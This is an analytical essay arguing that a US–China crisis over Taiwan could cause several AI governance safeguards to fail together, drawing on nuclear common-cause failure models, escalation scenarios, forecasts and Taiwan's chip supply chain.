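# A Taiwan or great-power crisis as a common cause of AI governance failure

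## How one crisis could defeat several AI safeguards at once

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence models of the day. Many people in the field expect such companies to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than that, could follow quickly if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The paper argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would endanger even the winner. It would raise the risk of war and tempt each side to skimp on safety, and people could lose control of the AI they had built.

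Training one of these models means running vast amounts of data through many thousands of specialised chips. For at least a decade, more data and more of this computing power, known as compute, have steadily led to better models. Training produces the model weights, the long list of numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it.

Five kinds of safeguard might keep AI systems safe. Control over chips works because frontier training needs many chips and few factories can make them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals that treat chips much as arms control treats fissile material, on the grounds that a government that decides who gets the scarce ingredient can influence who builds the dangerous technology. Talks between the United States and China let the two countries warn each other of accidents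 and, in more ambitious schemes, agree on limits that neither would accept alone. Outside scrutiny lets independent testers, regulators and the press check what an AI company says about its own models. Domestic restraint covers the laws, voluntary commitments and company policies that limit how people build or use AI within one country. Protection against theft keeps model weights away from anyone who would run the model with its limits removed.

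The claim is that a single military crisis between the two countries, most plausibly over Taiwan, could disable several of these safeguards at once, perhaps all five. A blockade or war would cut the supply of advanced chips, many of which come from Taiwan. Washington and Beijing would stop talking to each other about AI. Security agencies would take charge of the AI companies, and outsiders could no longer see what the companies were doing. Politicians would suspend domestic limits that seemed to slow the country down. Each side's spies would try harder to steal or sabotage the other's models.

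The closest published forerunner is an online essay, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. It predicts that a war over Taiwan would disrupt access to compute, and warns that if leaders recognised the importance of AGI during the war, the result could be secret government projects and attacks on data centres, with little room for safety research or coordination. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) makes a broader version of the argument. It defines a risk factor as something that affects several threats to humanity's survival or long-term future at once, and counts great-power tension as one because it makes cooperation harder and speeds up the development of dangerous technology. The post leaves this effect out of its numerical model because its size is too uncertain. It also notes an opposing consideration, that countries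 which do not cooperate also do not all adopt the same bad policy.

### What engineers mean by a common-cause failure

Nuclear safety engineers have worried about this kind of problem since at least the 1970s, because a reactor also relies on several protections at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) defines a common-cause failure as one in which a shared cause makes several redundant components fail within the period when the plant needs them.

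The failures need not happen at the same time or in the same way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of two motor-operated valves under the same badly controlled procedures. One valve fails because someone set its limit switch wrongly, while the other could fail because someone installed its packing wrongly. Finding the second valve's limit switch in order therefore doesn't show that the valve is safe. Engineers call the shared procedures a coupling factor because they expose both valves to the same cause of failure. The obvious candidate for a coupling factor among the AI safeguards is that nearly all of them depend on what the same two governments do.

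In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama burned through cables that served several safety systems. In lecture slides, the reliability engineer Zio (2025) lists the fire as a common-cause failure and warns that risk estimates that ignore dependent failures are far too low.

Suppose two pumps at a plant stop on the same afternoon. If the failures are independent, each pump has its own fault and the timing is a coincidence. In a cascade, the first pump stops and the second burns out under the extra load. In a common-cause failure, a fire damages the cables of both pumps, and the second would have stopped even if the first had kept running. Correlation means only that the pumps tend to stop together, which could result from a common cause, a cascade, or chance in a short record.

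The distinction decides what to do about it. Strengthening the link between the pumps prevents the cascade and does nothing about the fire. Likewise, if a chip shortage led Washington to break off talks, that would be a cascade, and a deal on chips might save the talks. If the same blockade ended the talks and stopped the chips, the deal would not help. (Engineers do not always keep the categories so far apart. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an unintended cascading effect from elsewhere in the plant among the things that can act as a shared cause.)

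The simplest way to put numbers on all this is the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that any one component fails. The model assigns a fixed share of that probability, β, to events that strike every copy at once, and leaves the rest to independent faults. The chance that all n copies fail is then roughly

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

In engineered systems, common causes typically account for about a tenth of failures. With β = 0.1, Q = 0.1 and five copies, the formula gives a 0.01 chance that all five fail from a common cause and about a 0.000006 chance that they all fail by coincidence. Adding more copies reduces only the second chance, so the chance of losing all of them stays at about one in a hundred.

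The model fits AI policy loosely because it describes copies of the same component, whereas the five safeguards are as different as a chip factory and a diplomatic channel. Their diversity protects against a shared design flaw, but it gives less protection against an outside event that reaches all of them. Nuclear analysts call events of this kind, such as earthquakes and floods, common-cause initiating events and study them separately from the failures of like components. A Taiwan crisis belongs in this category. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps a database of actual common-cause failures, which analysts use to estimate what share of failures have a common cause, but nobody has a comparable record of AI safeguards in a great-power crisis.

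### The arithmetic of five safeguards

Dung and Mai (2025) apply the same reasoning to technical AI safety in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They examine defence in depth, which means using several protections so that safety survives if some fail. They imagine ten techniques for making an AI system behave safely, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, it is 1 in 10, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Dung and Mai then compare seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of those conditions. One is an unwillingness to accept the sacrifices that safety requires, often weaker performance. A war could plausibly create that unwillingness.

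A crisis over Taiwan would fall between those two extremes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the five safeguards has a 0.1 chance of failing over some period. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

Now suppose that a crisis has a 0.1 chance of happening in the same period, and that it raises each safeguard's chance of failure to 0.7. To keep the overall chance for each safeguard at 0.1, the chance without a crisis has to be about 0.033, since 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.033 is about 0.1. The probability that all five fail becomes

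0.1 × 0.7⁵ + 0.9 × 0.033⁵ ≈ 0.017

That is some 1,700 times the independent figure.

| | Failures independent | Failures share a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Any given safeguard fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Three or more of the five fail | 0.0086 | 0.084 |
| All five fail | 0.00001 | 0.017 |

Each safeguard has the same 10% chance of failing in both columns, so someone who inspected them one at a time could not tell which column described their world. Almost all of the 0.017 probability of losing all five comes from the crisis; without a crisis, that probability is about four in a hundred million. The middle row, where the increase is about tenfold, may matter more in practice because a plan could fail well before its last safeguard does.

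The multiplier of 1,700 is only a rough guide because it depends heavily on the inputs. If the crisis raises each safeguard's chance of failure to 0.3 instead of 0.7, the multiplier drops to about 25. If the crisis is just as damaging but has a probability of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 170. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently of one another once the crisis has begun. If failures cascaded, with each helping to cause the next, the crisis's contribution could rise from 0.017 towards 0.07. Under all these changes, the crisis still raises the joint risk, which can be large even when each individual risk looks modest.

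The illustration also helps show which new safeguards are worth having. Adding a sixth that is equally vulnerable to a crisis lowers the chance of total failure from 0.017 to 0.012. Making one of the original five immune to the crisis, so that its chance of failure is always 0.1, would lower the chance of losing all five to 0.0024, about a seventh of the original figure. Dung and Mai draw the same lesson for technical research, where they would often prioritize a technique that fails differently from the others over one that fails less often.

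### What the claim depends on

To get from an invented example to a real danger, the argument needs four premises.

1. A military crisis between the United States and China could happen while companies are building the AI systems that the safeguards exist to manage.
2. The crisis would harm each of the safeguards.
3. The harms would coincide.
4. Existing plans do not allow for such a crisis.

The first premise concerns whether a crisis would come before AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that many now expect AGI within a decade. A crisis after that transition would come too late to matter for this argument. A crisis before it might also postpone it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a conflict would almost certainly slow AI down by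 cutting off compute, and that enough mutual sabotage could delay AGI significantly. Failed safeguards would matter less while AI development was slowed, so the argument requires them to stay broken for longer than the slowdown lasts.

The second premise may hold for some safeguards but not others, and a crisis might even strengthen some of them. A government that posts guards at an AI company may make theft harder while making outside scrutiny impossible. A scare can also push rivals to talk. The illustration leaves out these differences because it uses 0.7 for every safeguard. If one safeguard were an exception, the argument would still hold, but the risk would be considerably smaller, as the sevenfold improvement shows. A safeguard that survives a milder crisis might still fail in a worse one. Similarly, when one emergency generator at a nuclear plant fails and its twin passes a test,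 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not treat the twin as certain to work, because by that standard any event short of a damaged core would show no risk.

On the third premise, the engineers' definition requires only that the failures fall within the period when the system is needed. That period may be 24 hours for a reactor's safety equipment, but it could be years for AI. If talks collapsed in the first week of a crisis and domestic limits lapsed ten months later, the two would still count as a joint failure, provided nobody had restored the talks in between.

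The fourth premise is the easiest to check because it is a claim about documents. Some plans rely on several of the exposed safeguards together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead negotiations on banning the largest training runs, monitoring chip production and verifying how people use chips, so a breakdown between the two governments would stall all three. Other plans provide for war, but only for a war caused by AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a single American-led effort, calls for detailed planning in case a nuclear-armed rival threatens to strike because it believes the project is about to give the United States a decisive advantage. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says that forecasters also mostly assume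 any conflict over Taiwan would be about AI, and that it is quite possible China would act for other reasons, before either government had begun to take AGI seriously.

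## The forms a Taiwan crisis could take, and whether the AI race makes one likelier

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy roughly 100 miles off the Chinese coast. The Chinese Communist Party has never ruled it but claims it as Chinese territory. When the Communists won the civil war in 1949, the defeated Kuomintang moved its government to the island, and the two sides have had separate governments ever since. Beijing wants what it calls reunification, preferably by peaceful means, but has never renounced the use of force. The government in Taipei holds that only Taiwan's people can decide their future.

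The United States is Taiwan's main arms supplier, though the two have no formal diplomatic ties. American law provides for selling Taiwan weapons and leaves open whether American forces would fight for it. Most presidents have kept the answer vague to discourage Beijing from attacking and Taipei from declaring independence. In March, The Washington Times (2026) noted that President Donald Trump had not said whether the United States would defend the island.

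### From a drill to an invasion

A Taiwan crisis could escalate through five stages: a large drill, a quarantine, a blockade, missile strikes or the seizure of outlying islands, and an invasion. It could stop at any stage or skip some. China would almost certainly make the first military move, though perhaps in response to a political one. The possible triggers in Asia Society's *The Stakes* include a visit to Taiwan by Trump, a formal deployment of American troops there and a new American security guarantee.

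In a large drill, Chinese ships and aircraft rehearse an attack, usually for days or a few weeks at most. A drill becomes dangerous if the forces around the island switch from rehearsing a blockade to enforcing one, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* warns that frequent exercises could make that switch quick.

In a quarantine, Chinese coast guard vessels inspect or divert ships bound for Taiwan, and Beijing presents this as ordinary law enforcement. It could last for months because nobody has to shoot as long as shipping companies comply, and Beijing could tighten or relax it at will. Taiwan and the United States would have to choose between tolerating it and risking the first shot. The Chinese coast guard already practises some of what a quarantine would require. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) counts 72 coast guard incursions so far in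 2026, and November's included law-enforcement patrols in waters east of Taiwan where Taipei claims economic rights.

A blockade uses military force to stop Taiwan's sea and air traffic. It could last for months, depending on Taiwan's stocks of fuel and food and on whether anyone tries to break through. Experts disagree about whether Beijing would choose one. *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (Michaels and Williams, 2025) describes a two-day exercise in which 25 experts planned the campaign from Beijing's side. Some players thought a blockade was an ideal way to apply gradual pressure, while others thought it would draw in the US Navy and give Taiwan time to bring its forces to full readiness.

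The same players found limited missile strikes more plausible than an invasion. In their leading scenario, China strikes Taiwan's military infrastructure while offering mild surrender terms, including local autonomy and the survival of democratic institutions. They doubted that anyone in Taiwan would believe the offer after Beijing's crackdown in Hong Kong. China could instead seize a lightly defended outlying island near the mainland, such as Kinmen. Fighting on this scale might be short. A German Marshall Fund study (2026) of how a conflict would hurt China describes a minor one lasting several weeks, in which Chinese forces surround Taiwan after a series of deadly clashes at sea and in the air.

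An invasion would need weeks or months of visible preparation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a wargame of one (republished by The Republic of Agora, 2023). The opening bombardment always destroys most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours, and tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers then cross the strait. In the scenario CSIS considered most likely, they get stuck near the beaches while American submarines and aircraft cripple the invasion fleet. Chinese planners would want a quick victory, and *Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2026) describes a concept that Chinese military researchers published in 2025 for cutting off and rapidly capturing the capital, although it is not yet doctrine. If such an attempt failed, the war could become very long.

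It is also uncertain whether China would attack American forces at the outset. Many wargames assume that it would, but the players in Michaels and Williams's exercise came to think this made little sense, since the United States might stay out if it wasn't attacked. Most of the players were based in the United States and none had seen China's plans, so their view is informed guesswork, but it suggests that a crisis could begin with several weeks in which the two powers are hostile but not at war.

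A year-long quarantine of Taiwan, though less violent than a three-week exchange of missiles, could keep Washington and Beijing from discussing AI for longer.

### The situation in late 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026. Since the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Trump has held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion and called it a "negotiating chip". After the second, in Washington in September, he said only that Taiwan had come up and that Xi understood his position. At the third, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations, according to Chinese state media (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). By the same account, Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan's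 independence. Xi also called for cooperation on AI safety, so the dispute over Taiwan has not yet stopped the two leaders from talking about AI.

The mood was friendly, but analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) doubted it would last, partly because of new American restrictions on AI chips.

Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, China sent an unusually large fleet to sea without announcing an exercise. *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say* (Lee and Blanchard, 2026) cites a Taiwanese security official who said that China had massed more than 100 vessels at one point, a larger deployment than in its last named drill around Taiwan. The official thought China was rehearsing a blockade and wider operations in the Pacific. *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t* (Yang, 2026) offers the calmer explanation that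 several separate operations probably overlapped.

The air activity is inconclusive. Connell reports 294 Chinese military flights around Taiwan in November 2026, the most in any month that year but 27% fewer than in November 2025. There were none on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections.

### How likely an attack is

Much of the talk about 2027 goes back to March 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the region, told Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years. American officials also say that Xi told his military to be ready to take the island by 2027, an order that China has never publicly confirmed. Such an order would not by itself mean that China intends to invade. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that on 27 October 2026 General Ronald Clark, who commands US Army forces in the Pacific, said his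 own troops were still working to the 2027 date, but as a deadline for being prepared rather than a prediction of war.

In the most authoritative public judgment, the annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026, the US intelligence community found that China's leaders did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. Reuters reported on 1 October that US officials thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely (*US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline*, The Straits Times, 2026).

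An invasion of Taiwan would be extraordinarily hard. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to the March US intelligence assessment, Chinese officials recognise a "high risk of failure". China has not fought a major war since 1979 and has never attempted a large amphibious assault. Xi's anti-corruption purges have left the seven-seat commission that runs the military with only two active members, one of them Xi himself. The China analyst Amanda Hsiao, quoted in Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?*, concluded in March that the purges had in effect ruled out an invasion for at least two years.

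Beijing also has a political reason to wait. Taiwan elects a president in 2028, and some Chinese officials hope the winner will be more open to unification. In a major speech on Taiwan on 12 November 2026, Xi urged peaceful reunification and did not mention force.

The same election is one of the main reasons to worry. The people who told Reuters that an invasion before 2028 was unlikely also thought that Beijing might use force if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, won a fourth consecutive term. *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha 2026) reports that the DPP made large gains in November's local elections, although it failed to unseat Kuomintang incumbents in key cities.

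An analysis from The Prospect Foundation points out that China's pressure has pushed Taiwan further from political or economic integration, which closes off peaceful unification while the Chinese military grows stronger. Being unprepared may not stop China from going to war. Mao sent light infantry against far better-armed American forces in Korea in 1950, and fought India in 1962 just after a catastrophic famine (ICDS, 2026). In both cases he saw an immediate threat to China's security, so ICDS still expects Xi to hold back unless Taiwan crosses one of Beijing's red lines.

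The official reassurance also covers only invasion. A government that has put off an invasion could still order a quarantine or a blockade. The March assessment forecast that China would keep working towards annexation by means short of conflict, but some China experts still thought the assessment played down the danger (The Washington Times, 2026).

Public forecasts vary widely, partly because their questions differ. The table draws on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, prices from the prediction market Manifold quoted in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, and two Metaculus pages, *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?* and *Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (casens, 2022).

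| Question | Probability | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will China's military invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island between 25 November 2025 and 25 May 2026? | 1% | RAND Forecasting Initiative | December 2025 |
| Will China invade by the end of 2027? | 22% | Manifold traders | By mid-2026 |
| Will China invade before 2030? | 37% | Manifold traders | By mid-2026 |
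| Will China mount a full-scale blockade before 2030? | 40% | 90 Metaculus users | November 2025 |
| Will China mount a full-scale blockade before 2035? | 70% | 90 Metaculus users | November 2025 |
| Will China invade by 2035, if it has not disavowed force? | 41% | 19 Metaculus users | Undated |

These estimates are hard to reconcile. A 1% chance every six months would add up to about 8% by 2030, far below the 40% that Metaculus users gave for a blockade alone. Either forecasters expect the danger to rise steeply from 2028, as the American officials do, or the groups disagree. The 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 looks too high next to the official assessments, and the essay that quotes it also says it is probably a bit high. The table has no estimate for a quarantine, which is probably more likely than a blockade.

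An invasion before 2028 therefore seems unlikely. A blockade or quarantine by the mid-2030s is a serious possibility, and the 10% chance of a crisis in the earlier illustration may be too low for a period that long.

### Whether AI could cause the war

None of these forecasts depends on AI, but some researchers worry that the race to build AGI could itself give China a reason to attack. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, develops this worry most fully. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", one of the report's eight possible futures, the United States is pulling ahead in AI while its export controls deny China the most advanced chips. China's leaders fear economic strangulation, a loss of control at home and permanent inferiority, so they decide to act while they still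 can, perhaps by threatening to take Taiwan by force. The report compares this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941, when its leaders preferred war to decline under American sanctions.

Spelled out, the argument for a preventive attack has five premises.

1. The first country to build AGI would gain a large and lasting advantage.
2. China's leaders believe this and expect the United States to get there first.
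3. They see no cheaper way to catch up or to slow the Americans down.
4. A move against Taiwan would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI.
5. War, with its risk of nuclear escalation, looks better to them than losing the race.

Whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage matters less here than whether leaders think it would. In RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action. But the participants were advising the American government, and the exercises show only that the belief can change what people recommend. There is little public evidence that Xi holds this belief strongly enough to go to war over it. The Washington Times's summary of the March assessment lists three things that would influence a Chinese decision to attack, none of which is AI: the military's readiness,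 Taiwan's politics and the likelihood of American intervention.

China would probably have less drastic options than attacking Taiwan. It could steal model weights, smuggle chips, build up its own chip industry or sabotage American data centres. One proposed deterrent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, relies on the threat of such sabotage. Pavel and colleagues cite two cases in which states took military risks to stop a rival from getting a dangerous technology, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Neither is much like a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was far weaker than the United States, and Stuxnet was covert sabotage, which a state can use instead of going to war.

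It is less clear who would lose more from a halt in Taiwanese chip production. China also depends on Taiwan for much of its computing power. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might keep its lead because it would still have Intel and the Arizona factory of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and would stop selling chips to China. But tighter American export controls leave China with less to lose if the supply ends for everyone, which strengthens this part of the argument even if the controls also slow Chinese AI.

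Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy, both of which might restrain it from going to war. They also chose their scenarios for impact rather than likelihood, and interviewed mainly AI experts, who may give technology too much weight. The argument needs all five premises to hold at once, so the war it describes is possible but not especially likely. Some scholars expect the opposite effect. Sarah Kreps, for example, argues in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster progress towards AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable.

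A stronger objection is that Beijing's aims have little to do with chips. It claimed Taiwan for decades before the island had a major chip industry. The Washington Examiner's *China pursuing nonviolent unification with Taiwan, unlikely to invade in 2027* (2026) reports that the March assessment links unification to Xi's goal of "national rejuvenation" by 2049, which doesn't depend on the island's chip factories. AI could still affect the risk indirectly. Focus Taiwan's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reports that the assessment also found China keeps the option of force partly to counter what it sees as American efforts to use Taiwan to contain its rise. Beijing could easily see chip controls as part of that effort.

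War could also come first, for reasons unrelated to AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China's leaders may see the next few years as a window to act before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country, and that Xi, who was 72 when the essay appeared, might want unification as a legacy. The essay concedes that this matters less to anyone confident that superintelligence is well on its way before 2030. But American officials see the danger rising from 2028, so such a war could begin while companies are building the most dangerous systems.

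The cause of a Taiwan crisis would affect how it unfolded. If China acted out of fear of American AI, both governments would already be treating AI as a military matter, and their talks about it might have failed before the crisis began. In a war over sovereignty, AI safeguards might last longer, at least until leaders recognized that AI could help the war effort.

### Whether chips protect Taiwan

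Many people in Taiwan and Washington hope that Taiwan's chip industry makes war less likely, an idea they call the silicon shield. They reason that China and the United States both need the chips, so China would hesitate to destroy the supply and the United States would fight to protect it.

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, think this gets the mechanism wrong. They argue that TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers protects Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, Japan supplies specialised chemicals, and much of the design software is American. Without these, a captured factory would soon be useless. If TSMC could make advanced chips using only Taiwanese materials and machines, they argue, China would have a reason to invade, because it could seize the factories and run them.

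That is a good reason not to invade Taiwan for its factories, but China's main reasons are political, and a blockade does not aim to capture anything. Pham and Scholten also discuss the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. By that logic, export controls weaken the shield, because a threat to cut China off from advanced chips loses its force once Washington has already done so. This may be the most plausible way the AI race makes a war more likely, since it requires only that China's leaders have less to lose, whether or not they believe in AGI.

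Chips might also draw the United States into a war. TSMC is spending about $250 billion on ten plants in the United States, and Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that the partnership will give Washington a stake in defending the island that he thinks it should not have. That stake could grow while the American plants depend on TSMC's engineers in Taiwan, then shrink once the plants can run without them and the United States has less need of Taiwan's factories. If so, moving production abroad would make a crisis less damaging to the chip supply but could eventually make Beijing less afraid of starting one.

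### Crises that begin elsewhere

The United States and China could also fight over something other than Taiwan. The RAND report *Thinking Through Protracted War With China* has nine scenarios, ranging from proxy wars to direct conflict, and according to the Taipei Times (2025), only two directly involve Taiwan. A war could start in the South China Sea, where Chinese and Philippine vessels regularly confront each other over disputed reefs, or in Korea, where American troops are stationed in the South and China is allied with the North. The United States has defence treaties with the Philippines and South Korea, so Beijing would have less reason to hope that Washington would stay out than it would in a war over Taiwan.

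Each conflict would affect the chip supply differently. A clash in the South China Sea would leave Taiwan's factories running unless the fighting spread north or disrupted their shipping. A war in Korea would threaten the supply of memory chips that AI processors need, because two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of them. The effects on talks, secrecy, domestic rules and espionage would probably be much the same as in a Taiwan crisis, because they depend on how hostile the two governments are rather than where the fighting starts.

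## The loss of Taiwan's chips

Control over chips depends on Taiwan more directly than any other safeguard does. Most of the few factories that can make advanced AI chips are in Taiwan, which China might blockade. But losing the factories would also slow AI down, so it is not obvious that the loss would make the world less safe.

### From design to data centre

American companies design most leading AI chips. Nvidia and AMD sell theirs to many customers, and OpenAI designed its first in-house chip, Jalapeño, with the American company Broadcom. All of these companies pay TSMC to manufacture their chips.

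TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, in factories called fabs. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), a CSIS study of a Chinese blockade, puts TSMC's share at more than 60% of the chips that companies order from outside manufacturers and more than 90% of the most advanced ones. *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) also gives a figure of over 90% for advanced chips. These figures include what TSMC makes outside Taiwan, but most of its production is still on the island.

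The next step is packaging, which joins the several pieces of silicon in an AI processor to stacks of fast memory so that data travels only a tiny distance. The memory comes mainly from South Korea. Taiwan does much of the packaging, and Taiwanese companies also build the finished processors into servers.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, reports in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, and that AMD uses two Taiwanese packaging companies and three Taiwanese server makers for its rival system, Helios. Server assembly would probably be the easiest of these steps to move out of Taiwan, since it needs far less specialised equipment than a fab does.

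A chip is unusable until it has been through every production step, so TSMC's share of fabrication can understate how much of the supply depends on Taiwan. If a tenth of the world's AI chips were fabricated outside Taiwan but every chip still had to be packaged there, a blockade would stop the whole supply.

### What the Arizona plants can replace

TSMC is building a second base in Phoenix, Arizona, where it says it plans to invest $265 billion, up from $12 billion when it announced the project in 2020. The dates in the table come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). Process names such as "3 nm" refer to generations of technology, and a smaller number means a newer generation.

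| Arizona plant | Process | Progress | Target for volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | In production | Reached in late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Structure finished in 2025; equipment to arrive from late 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Equipment to arrive from September 2027 | End of the decade |
| Fifth fab | Not announced | Ground broken on 4 December 2026 | Not announced |
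| First packaging plant | Not applicable | Early construction | Not announced |

The first fab already makes AI chips. In July 2026 it produced the first Nvidia GB300 processors made in Arizona. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that they still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging. During a blockade, such chips would pile up in Phoenix unless another company could package them.

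TSMC can speed up when customers push. In January it brought its second Arizona fab forward from 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). But once the building is finished, TSMC still has to install the equipment and get the line to produce working chips consistently, and each customer has to test its designs on the new line.

Taiwan will keep most of TSMC's newest production even if the company completes all the fabs it has announced in Arizona. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* says that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond will be in Arizona once they are complete. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* says that TSMC can legally make its 2 nm generation in the United States only after a newer one is running in Taiwan, which it expects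 by late 2028.

Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. CFR doubts that Taiwanese investment will make much difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage, given shortages of labour and water. On the current schedule, the United States would have one advanced TSMC fab and no TSMC packaging plant if a crisis came in early 2027. By 2029 it should have at least two fabs, and perhaps some packaging. American officials see the danger of an attack rising from 2028, when much of this capacity may still be unfinished.

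### How a crisis would stop production

A military drill would probably do little to Taiwan's chip output beyond delaying some ships and flights. A quarantine could do much more by cutting off the fuel that generates the fabs' electricity. Chips are light and valuable enough to leave by air, so they could still be exported even if Chinese coast guard vessels turned back every cargo ship. But Taiwan imports 97% of its energy. According to official figures for February 2026 in *封鎖啟示錄* (roughly, "Lessons of a blockade"), a special report by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, natural gas generated 50.6% of the island's power, and gas stocks would last 11 days.

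*Lights Out?* is the most detailed public study of what would follow. CSIS ran 26 wargames set in 2028. In 21, it fixed how far each side would escalate, on a scale with four levels for China (from coast guard boardings to a wider war) and four for Taiwan and the United States. In the other five, the players chose for themselves. Computer models calculated which merchant ships were available, how many got through and how their cargo affected Taiwan's economy. The players then made decisions for the next week, and the games ran for up to 20 weeks.

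Taiwan's natural gas ran out after about ten days in every scenario. Without new shipments, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted 20. Cancian assumes that shipping companies would stay away once China's coast guard had boarded and seized several vessels, so China could cause a shortage without sinking any ships. Taiwan's forces could defeat a blockade that used only the coast guard and other nonmilitary vessels. When China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out, 40% of the ships bound for Taiwan were lost.

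CSIS also calculated that if nothing got through, electricity production would fall to 20% of its normal level by the ninth week, enough only for emergency services (CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025)). Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops at that level. Before then, Taipei could ration power in favour of the fabs.

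The outcome depends heavily on preparation and American help. With larger stocks and other preparations, Taiwan still had 80% of its electricity in week eight. In one game with American convoys, production dropped to 35% and recovered fully by week 20, with the loss of more than a hundred merchant ships and hundreds of aircraft. Convoys would help much less if China bombed the power grid. These figures come from models rather than experience. In a real blockade the level of escalation would not be fixed, and two of the five free-play games ended in general war.

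Taiwan had a milder test in 2026, when war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz and interrupted its gas shipments from Qatar. In June, Taiwan's state oil company hoped they would resume in September (Liu, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*, 2026). *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026) reports that domestic supply was still stable in late July. That month, Taiwan's economics ministry also dismissed a warning from Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, that an energy disruption in Taiwan could devastate the world economy (Focus Taiwan, *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*, 2026).

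The ministry had some reason for confidence, but losing a supplier is a different test from a blockade. Taiwan can replace a lost supplier by buying from another, whereas a blockade would stop every supplier's ships at once. The same is true of industrial gases. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025. Replacing some of that gas with imports from elsewhere would leave them just as exposed to a blockade.

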